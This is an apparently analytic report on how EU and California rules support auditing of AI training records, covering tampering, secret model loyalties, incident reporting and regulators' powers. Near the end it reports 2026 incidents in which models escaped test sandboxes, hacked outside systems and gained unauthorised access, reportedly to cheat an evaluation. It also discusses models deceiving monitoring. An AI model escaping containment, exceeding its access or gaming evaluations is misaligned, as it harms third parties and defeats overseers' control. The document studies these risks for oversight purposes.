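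Most companies that modify someone else's model don't have to complete the form. The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 8 × 10^24. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take less than a hundred-thousandth of that, but could change the model's behaviour considerably. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. People using a product built on a fine-tuned model may therefore be using weights that neither the original developer nor the company that modified them has documented.

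### When a changed model needs a new document

To an auditor, a model is one exact set of weights, but the European Commission uses the word much more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and anything the provider develops from it later, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission reasons that techniques such as merging and quantisation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further development by the original provider never creates a new model, because the computing threshold applies only to other companies.

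This benefits safety because a provider's duty to manage systemic risk continues through every update. But it also means one "model" in the EU's sense can include many sets of weights that behave differently.

Providers may use one public summary for several models or versions if the contents would be identical and the summary lists them all. Models trained on different data can have identical summaries, because much of the summary consists of ticked boxes and general descriptions. If the contents differ, the summary for a modified version of a released model need only cover the data used for the modification and link to the original model's summary. An auditor would have to combine the two summaries without knowing exactly which weights the modification started from.

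A provider that trains a released model further must update the summary only if the new data would change its contents. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. A provider that trained the model again on the same data, but with a different reward, would not have to update the summary. The European Commission's template has a space for links to previous versions of the summary, which would help an auditor see what changed.

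Under Oliver and Bommasani's Transparency chapter, signatories update the documentation form to reflect relevant changes, including for new versions of the same model, but the chapter sets no deadline in days or months. They keep old versions of the documentation for ten years from the date the model was placed on the market, not from the date of each document. The ten years probably start with the model's first release, because the AI Act defines placing on the market as the first time a provider makes a model available there, and later versions count as the same model. If so, a company that replaced documentation in the ninth year could delete the old version about a year later.

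Signatories also don't have to keep the old weights. If a company has deleted every copy, an auditor who finds a hash in an eight-year-old form will have no file to compare it with.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, does not define the phrase. Each large developer must explain in its frontier AI framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they may have no published test for what counts as substantial.

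An auditor can hold a company to a published test. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). But the company writes the test, and the framework is about catastrophic risk, so the test probably will be too. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Under a framework like that, training that made a model much better at designing pathogens would probably count as a substantial modification, while training that made it favour one company's products probably would not.

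Even a new report would not have to cover training, but it would give a release date, which an auditor could compare with the deployment log.

### Models that are never released

The EU's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and California's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model to third parties. A company can use a model internally without doing either. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

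In the European Commission's view, internal use also counts as placing a model on the EU market if that use is essential to a product or service the company supplies to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that developed its own model and used it to decide on loans would probably be covered.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that an AI company's own engineers use to write code or run experiments. Pistillo sets out an argument that it does. Under recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts the system into service. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. An internal coding agent is a model combined with tools, so it could be such a system.

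There are several arguments on the other side. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and another provision exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads that exemption as not covering a model with several purposes. But under recital 97, the duties also should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company could plausibly argue that this describes its coding agent, at least until its products depend on the agent's work. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

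The table applies these rules to a model large enough for SB 53, made by a large developer.

| How the company uses the model | EU public summary and technical documentation | SB 53 transparency report | SB 53 internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in the EU and California | Required | Required | Only for risks from the company's own use |
| Runs an internal process that is essential to a service for EU customers | Required, on the Commission's reading | Not required | Covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use |
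| Gives it to its own engineers as a coding agent | Disputed | Not required | Covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use |
| Studies it as a prototype before release | Probably not required yet | Not required | Covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use |

The Commission may learn of a model before its release. Before the large pre-training run starts, a provider has to estimate how much computing it will use. If the estimate is above the systemic-risk threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification gives the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and explains the estimate. An auditor with access to the notification could ask what happened to a planned model that was never released, but would learn almost nothing about the model's data or training.

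California's internal-use summaries cover risk, and the statute doesn't require a developer to list its internal models, identify their weights, describe their training, or state which systems they can reach. A developer might include some of this to explain a risk, but it could also describe its internal models only as a group. An outside auditor would have to ask the company for the summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the statute doesn't require a report on these summaries.

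SB 53 may not cover small internal models. A separate model trained with 10^24 operations to filter data or score answers would be far below the law's threshold of 10^26. But a grader fine-tuned from a frontier model would be covered, because the total includes the computing used for the original model.

These gaps matter because an internal model can shape the models that people later use. It may write their training examples, grade their answers or edit the code that trains them. Pistillo cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that was built on Gemini models and made their training more efficient. If someone tampered with such an agent, it could alter a successor's training before any public document about either model existed. The public summary need only describe an unreleased model that generated synthetic data, and it has no field for a model that wrote the training code.

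The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for models with systemic risk. As Pistillo points out, a signatory's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An auditor could use these descriptions to work out which models influenced which, and then ask for the logs.

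### New weights under an old name

Suppose a company offers an AI adviser as an online service. The model has a trillion weights and took 3.0 × 10^26 operations to train, so both SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply. Three months after release, the company fine-tunes the model on 10,000 more conversations and loads the new weights onto its servers under the old name.

At 2,000 tokens each, the conversations contain 20 million tokens, and training on them once takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Rounding can make the total on the documentation form off by 5 × 10^24 operations, about 40,000 times as much. The name, web address and number of weights stay the same. If the company had already written that it fine-tunes the model on conversations, that is still true. The company must document relevant changes, but every field on the form might still be true. It can keep writing "N/A" under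 dependencies, because the Commission regards the new weights as the same model.

One line of the public summary might change. The template asks for the month in which the provider last collected training data, so that entry would be outdated if the conversations were collected later. The provider could probably wait for the next six-monthly update to correct it. If it had collected the conversations before the original release, the date would stay the same.

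In California, the company would use the test in its own framework to decide whether the modification is substantial. If 10,000 conversations about consumer advice don't affect any dangerous capability, it would probably decide that the modification isn't substantial and publish nothing. The EU Model Report is more likely to mention the change, because it must describe the versions in use and how their systemic risks differ. But the company might not regard the new weights as a separate version.

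Customers could therefore use the new weights for months while the company's documents stayed the same, and the company might have broken no rule. The same would be true of the documents if an insider had secretly trained the new weights and loaded them. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by hashing the weights on the servers and looking for the training run that produced them. A company update would have a record that starts from the old hash and ends at the new one. The insider's weights would have no such record unless the insider had forged it. If the company had offered the model as a download, the new file would not match the hash on the form, and anyone who had kept the old hash could see that the model had changed.

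## Recording who was allowed to change the training

If an auditor finds a training dataset that doesn't match its hash, or weights on a company's servers that can't be traced to a training run, they have to find out who made the change and whether that person was allowed to make it. That requires a list of the people and software with access to the data, code and weights, a record of who approved each change, and a log of the changes. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to publish any of these, but some of their security rules come close.

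### Weight security in California

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording, which AGORA reproduces, covers tampering or theft by employees or outsiders.

The requirement to protect model weights doesn't mention training data, training code or reward settings. An insider who swaps a fine-tuning file changes the weights only indirectly, through an approved training run. A lawyer could argue that this is still an unauthorised modification, but a company could reasonably describe only how it guards the stored weights.

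The framework must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its processes. A company could meet this requirement by describing a safety committee, without stating who can approve a new dataset.

Specific promises matter because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer promises that two people will approve every change to stored weights, a change with one approval is a violation. A violation would be much harder to prove if the developer promised only to restrict access "as appropriate".

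### Insiders in the EU code

Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The list does not include modification. Each signatory sets a Security Goal naming the threat actors it intends to protect against, which must include insiders.

An appendix lists the objectives signatories must achieve and a measure for each. One objective is "reduction of the risk of sabotage to model training and use", and its measure is "checking training data for indications of tampering". This measure is the most direct rule about tampered training data in either regime. It doesn't specify which data a company must check, how often, by what method, or what record it must keep. Comparing hashes would count as checking, but so might having someone read a small sample, which would probably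 miss a few hundred altered documents. The objective is broad enough to cover an altered reward rubric, but the measure covers only data. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

Under the appendix, signatories keep a registry of every device and location that stores model weights, and receive alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. They authorise each person and program that can access unreleased weights, and recheck those permissions at least every six months. They also run background checks on people who have, or might obtain, read or write access. An auditor could use these records to narrow down who might have replaced a set of weights, but the appendix requires no similar registry for datasets or graders.

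Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than at least one model the public can download, so more models become exempt as downloadable models improve. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download something better for free, but it makes less sense for tampering, because a hidden loyalty in a mid-range model can harm the people who rely on it whether or not a stronger model exists.

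### What the AI Office learns

A signatory's Safety and Security Framework gives the AI Office a high-level description of its processes. The more specific Model Report covers the Security Goal, all the security measures in place, how they meet the goal, and the reasons for any departure from the appendix. It also includes any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office sees both documents unredacted, except for any redactions that national security law requires in the Model Report. The public may see only a summary.

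None of this includes an access list or a change log. The AI Office could ask for either, and the Commission's first demands for information in August 2026 covered cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make important safety choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. The code partly addresses this criticism. A Model Report must explain how the company decided to proceed with the model, and signatories must keep track of key decisions in managing systemic risk, in case the AI Office asks. But they need not keep this information in one place and may compile it on request. An auditor would have to check whether the underlying notes were written when the decision was made or only after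 the request.

Under Commitment 8, signatories allocate responsibility for systemic risk. The code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things:

- a board committee or other independent body oversees risk;
- the executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates;
- a different executive, with no responsibility for that work, monitors them;
- someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance.

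The European Commission published a study of this commitment on 28 October 2026. The study focuses on how to divide these four roles, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification. It interprets the commitment by its wording, legal context and purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

The division of roles would help an auditor decide whom to interview. An internal audit team could also test approvals throughout the year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a team can examine controls on models, systems and governance together, and keep up as the systems change. But Commitment 8 covers who manages systemic risk, so a company could meet it without listing who may edit the training data.

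### Policies, evidence and logs

The public summary and the documentation form have no field for who approved anything. The closest field on the form covers how and why the company made its key design choices in training. The company could name the people who made those choices, but it doesn't have to.

The Transparency chapter does use the word "integrity", but only for "the documented information", so it protects the form and not the training.

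Even a document that covers approvals may contain only a policy. An auditor also needs evidence that people followed the policy and a log of what they did. The table applies these distinctions to the consumer adviser whose reward rubric someone secretly altered.

| Record | Example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | "Two people must approve any change to a rubric" | Gives a rule to check the change against |
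| Evidence that people followed the policy | An internal auditor sampled 40 of the year's 2,000 rubric changes and found two approvals for each | Suggests that staff usually follow the rule, but had only a 2% chance of including this change |
| Log | The time, the account, the rubric's hash before and after, and the hash that each approver saw | Shows which account made the change and whether anyone approved that exact version |

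The EU and California documents consist mostly of policies, but the code also requires signatories to assess whether they have followed their own frameworks. They must do this at least once a year after placing the model on the market and include any instances where they did not follow them. The company's own assessment is therefore the evidence of whether it followed its policy.

In February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group accused the company of violating SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". Outsiders can read what a company promised in its framework, but they usually need internal records to determine whether it kept the promise.

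### Two companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU Safety and Security Framework.

OpenAI's document lists encryption, continuous monitoring, "multi-party approval, and detailed logging" among the protections for unreleased weights. An auditor could ask to see those approvals and logs. OpenAI is less definite about access to weights through software interfaces, writing that it "may" monitor and log grants of access. To guard against insiders, the company screens and trains staff, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes.

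OpenAI also names training data among the assets that its security programme protects from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". But the document doesn't describe approvals for changes to datasets, training code or rewards, or mention the EU appendix's check for tampered data. OpenAI describes its list of measures as non-exhaustive, so it may well do these things. The AI Office should learn more from OpenAI's unredacted Model Reports.

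OpenAI's framework does cite outside evidence, including ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These audits are better evidence than a policy, but an auditor of training would still need to know whether they covered the systems that hold datasets and reward settings, which the framework doesn't specify.

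Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The announcement says the framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents, but the announcement does not mention training data. An earlier version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy also focused on theft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a test from that policy, which was whether the company was protected against most attempts at "stealing model weights". In the policy, Anthropic promised controls against basic insider risk but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

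Anthropic (2026) has since proposed broader rules for the industry in its *Advanced AI Framework*. These would require security programmes to cover training infrastructure and internal development processes as well as weights, and to withstand insider threats.

### When the chief executive gives the order

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells a small team to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive personally. The team writes 5,000 fine-tuning conversations. Two managers approve the dataset, an engineer with the right permissions adds it to the training run, and the log records each step correctly. Customers, regulators and the rest of the staff hear nothing about it.

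If a chief executive has a model trained to be loyal to them, nobody has made an "unauthorized" modification in the ordinary sense of the word, and SB 53 doesn't define the term. A lawyer could argue that the chief executive had no authority to do this, because officers owe duties to the company and the board never gave them that power. That may be right, but an auditor couldn't establish it from an access log.

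The EU code's definition of insider threats is more helpful. It covers "hostile operations" by people with access to sensitive resources, and its first example is "senior management". A loyalty that serves the chief executive against the company's interests would fit this definition fairly easily. A loyalty that quietly promotes the company's own products would be harder to call hostile, at least from the company's point of view. In either case, most of the measures in the appendix keep people without permission away from the weights, and the chief executive has permission or can get it.

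Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity also rules out secret changes, so the chief executive's change is a violation even if every approval is valid. An auditor using this definition has to compare the training with what the company declared to outsiders as well as what it permitted internally.

For a model with systemic risk, one such declaration is the specification in the Model Report. If the specification omits the loyalty, it misstates the company's intentions, whereas the company's stated intention was still true in the case of the altered rubric. The code also lists "risks from concentration of power" as something signatories should consider when they identify systemic risks, so a company could not easily dismiss a loyalty to its leader as irrelevant. But the chief executive who ordered the loyalty could influence what the company writes in the report.

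A log would still help, though perhaps less than it seems. The team could label the dataset "customer service examples", and the managers might approve it based on that label. So the auditor would have to read the conversations or ask the people who wrote them. An internal auditor who reports to the board is better placed to do this than one who reports to the chief executive, which is a good reason for the code's emphasis on assurance to the board.

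### Whether a harmless loyalty is an incident

If a company discovers tampering, an incident report could give the authorities a dated account of it. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that found a loyalty in its model before it hurt anyone would not have to report it on that ground.

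Another of the statute's categories doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that hid a loyalty from the developer's monitoring might qualify if the loyalty could help cause a catastrophe, but a loyalty to one bank's credit cards almost certainly wouldn't.

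The EU code sets deadlines for an initial report according to the harm that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

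The category for cybersecurity breaches could cover some tampering that has hurt nobody. It includes "exfiltration", which the code's glossary defines to include "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opened the stored weights to alter them could therefore trigger a report, due within five days, but an engineer with valid access who added the loyalty through a dataset probably would not.

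The code also uses the term "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A company doesn't have to file an incident report for every near miss, but it must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. A near miss or a material change in the model's tendencies can be such a reason. The company would send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could therefore learn of a dangerous loyalty even if no incident had occurred, but it might not learn of one that only skewed product recommendations.

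The table compares incident-reporting duties for a model that both regimes cover, assuming the model has not deceived the company's monitoring.

| What the company discovers | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder altered the stored weights; nobody was hurt | Not required | Probably required |
| An engineer with valid access added a loyalty through the data; nobody was hurt | Not required | Probably not required |
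| The chief executive ordered a loyalty; nobody was hurt | Not required | Probably not required |
| The chief executive ordered a loyalty, and it led to one user's death | Unclear, because the company authorised the change | Required |

California's categories may not cover the last case. If the change was authorised, the category for unauthorised modification doesn't apply. One death is too few to count as a catastrophic risk, and "loss of control" might not fit either, because the model may have been under the chief executive's control all along. The EU code doesn't have this problem because its deadlines depend on the harm, not on who approved the change.

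An incident in July 2026 shows how much the two definitions can differ. Two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions no injuries. The EU code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, whereas the duty to report under SB 53 would probably depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI later asked California to require companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation.

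An EU report would also be more useful to an auditor because it must eventually cover the chain of events and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. A California report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The code warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident, and gives this as a reason to keep records beforehand. Signatories keep the information they gather for at least five years.

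Anthropic's proposal for new legislation would remove California's injury condition and make any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights reportable. That would cover the intruder, but the chief executive could still argue that the change was authorised.

### Whistleblowers

In the chief executive's scheme, the people who wrote the 5,000 conversations know what they wrote, so their evidence doesn't depend on the company's documents. They may also be able to explain what an innocent-looking log entry meant.

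SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain concerns, or using contracts to silence them. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a data engineer might not, and a contractor who writes training conversations is not an employee. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A model's hidden preference for one company's products might meet neither condition. California's general whistleblower law could still protect other employees who report that the company has broken the law.

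Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see these reports at least once a quarter, but the company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception is one of the few provisions in either regime designed for wrongdoing by a company's leaders. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

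In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. Someone who knew that a company had given the AI Office false documentation could report it, even if the hidden change posed no catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice says that a company with a healthy risk culture tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risk. These are examples of good practice, not separate commitments. Many frontier developers train their models in the United States, where EU law may not protect the engineers who know most.

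An outside auditor might never hear from these people. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but not to private auditors. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual summary containing only anonymised, aggregated information.

A lack of reports from staff is also weak evidence that nothing happened, especially if few people knew. If each person who knew about a hidden loyalty had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 67% with five people but only 20% with one. Requiring several people to approve each change also creates more potential witnesses, if they understand what they are approving. There might be hardly any witnesses if AI agents wrote the conversations and ran the training.

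## Who can check that the documents are true

Companies write all these documents about themselves. A description of training in the documentation form, or a promise in a frontier AI framework, is only the company's claim until an outsider tests it. In the EU, the AI Office can demand information and inspect models. In California, the Attorney General can sue. Some companies also show confidential material to outside researchers, largely on terms the company sets.

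### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under the Act, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The provider must answer, and it remains responsible if its lawyers send false or incomplete information on its behalf.

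*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may do this if the answers under Article 91 were not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating the systemic risks of a model in that class, for example after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and may request access to the model through APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) or other technical means, including source code.

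Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its documentation and public summary duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to answer a request properly. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for small companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

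The words "intentionally or negligently" matter in cases of tampering. If an employee secretly altered a dataset and the company described it wrongly as a result, the company might avoid a fine by showing that it took reasonable care. This would be harder to show if the company had never compared the files with their hashes.

The Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where a dialogue is not enough.

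### The 2026 rules on evaluations

The European Commission set out how evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When the Commission requests access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. Access may extend to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

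Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep the material secure. These conditions resemble the independence rules for accountants, except that the Commission chooses the expert, while a company usually chooses its own auditor.

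In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Otherwise, a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years begin when it stops. Each formal request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a company made a single false statement in 2026 and nobody looked into it until 2032, the Commission could have the documentation but no power to fine the company for that statement.

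### Whether these powers reach the training records

The implementing regulation does not mention datasets, training logs or checkpoints. Whether the Commission could obtain them depends on how it frames the request.

Article 91 is probably the Commission's best way to get logs and hashes. A provider must document its training process, and the Commission can hardly tell whether that documentation is accurate without seeing some of the records behind it. The Commission could therefore argue that those records are "necessary" to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, it could add that the provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity, which the Code of Practice links to checking training data for tampering.

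A provider could resist a request for complete logs by arguing that the Commission needs much less. The Commission may request only the items on the documentation form that are strictly necessary for its task, and the provider could apply the same reasoning to logs. It might also cite recital 108 of the Act, under which the AI Office should check whether a provider has published a summary without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The recital concerns copyright, so it should not prevent the AI Office from comparing a file with its hash. But it suggests that lawmakers did not expect the AI Office to go through training data item by item.

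Article 92 gives the Commission access to the model, so what it can inspect depends on what counts as part of the model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the start of the large pre-training run as one model, so a checkpoint is an earlier state of that model. A dataset is harder to describe as part of the model. The Commission could argue that it may have the same access as employees, and that engineers on the training team can open the datasets. A provider could answer that this equal access applies to the model, not to everything on the company's servers.

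The table gives the most plausible ground for each request. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Record | Ground for requesting it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation form | Article 91 covers it expressly | Some items may not be necessary for the task |
| Hashes, training logs and approval logs | Article 91, to test whether the documentation is accurate | The company did not have to keep them |
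| Full datasets | Article 91, especially if other records conflict | A sample or a list of hashes would be enough |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Article 92, as earlier states of the model | The evaluation concerns the model on the market |
| Weights on the company's servers | Article 92; the regulation names weights and hosting infrastructure | Few, once the AI Office has a ground for an evaluation |

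The objection about logs may be the hardest to overcome. The Commission can fine a company for withholding records, but not for withholding records it never made. The Commission could use Article 93 to make a provider correct a false summary, but probably not to make it start logging its training, because the measures have to serve existing duties and those duties do not include keeping such logs. It would have a better case for requiring logs after an evaluation that revealed a serious systemic risk, since better records might help reduce that risk.

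The AI Office also needs a reason connected to the Act before it can evaluate a model. For a model without systemic risk, it would have to suspect that the provider had broken a specific duty, such as by filing inaccurate documentation. A hidden preference for one company's credit cards would not be enough by itself. If the preference came from a secretly altered reward rubric and the documentation was general enough to remain true, there might be no such breach to investigate.

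### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation.

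The requests covered two subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they protect models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every such developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

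The Commission sent the other questions, which concerned copyright, to more than 30 companies. It contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These requests could lead to more and better summaries, but the summaries would still give an auditor only the level of detail in the template. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission also asked how companies train their models. No request for hashes, logs or checkpoints appears in these accounts, and Virkkunen spoke of models being stolen, not secretly altered.

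Two incidents prompted some of the safety questions. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the two companies requests after judging their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

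The Commission has since increased the pressure but has not announced a penalty. On 11 September, a spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information.

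The AI Office may lack the staff to examine many training runs closely. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

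Pour Demain and other groups have also urged EU leaders in an open letter to pay for more checking. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want to verify claims such as evaluation results and how much computing power providers use. Verified computing figures could help an auditor find a large undeclared training run, though not a small one.

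### Enforcement in California

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The statute has no equivalent of Articles 91 and 92, so the Attorney General would have to rely on the state's general investigative powers or on the exchange of evidence after filing a lawsuit. Both would first require a suspected violation, and few of the possible violations concern training.

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their own frameworks. A false account of fine-tuning data in a system card would violate the ban only if it also misled readers about one of those subjects. If a chief executive ordered that a model be trained to have a secret loyalty, then signed a report describing the model as safe, the good-faith exception should not protect them, provided that the false statement concerned catastrophic risk.

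California's penalties are also much lower than the EU's. Legislators cut the maximum per violation to $1 million, from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

California requires a large developer to summarise in its transparency report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but the law does not require an audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this requirement by saying so. A developer that did use them does not have to name them, publish their findings or describe what they saw.

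### The audit clause that California dropped

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for part of its passage through the legislature. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that large developers undergo a third-party audit every year from 2030. According to *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, it wanted to follow a recommendation from the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after he vetoed SB 1047, and it chose 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

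By September, legislators had removed the clause. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" but does not record who objected to audits in particular. Anthropic supported the bill, two business groups opposed it outright, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it.

The July version would also have given readers more information about outside evaluators:

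| Subject | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Outside assessments in the transparency report | Results, how much access the evaluator had and when, whether it was independent, and any constraints on its work or on what it could disclose | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Repeating the company's assessments | The company describes how far outsiders could reproduce them | No such item |
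| Outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Some protection from contracts that stop them reporting to the authorities | No such protection |

The information about constraints would have been especially useful, because a reader of a favourable assessment wants to know whether the evaluator was free to choose its own tests and publish a bad result.

Even so, the lost audit would have assessed whether the developer complied with its own safety protocol, not the training itself. That protocol had to describe how the developer protected unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, so the auditor might have tested access controls and found a change that nobody had approved. But if the protocol contained nothing about datasets or reward rubrics, the auditor would have had no reason to examine them.

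### Outside review in practice

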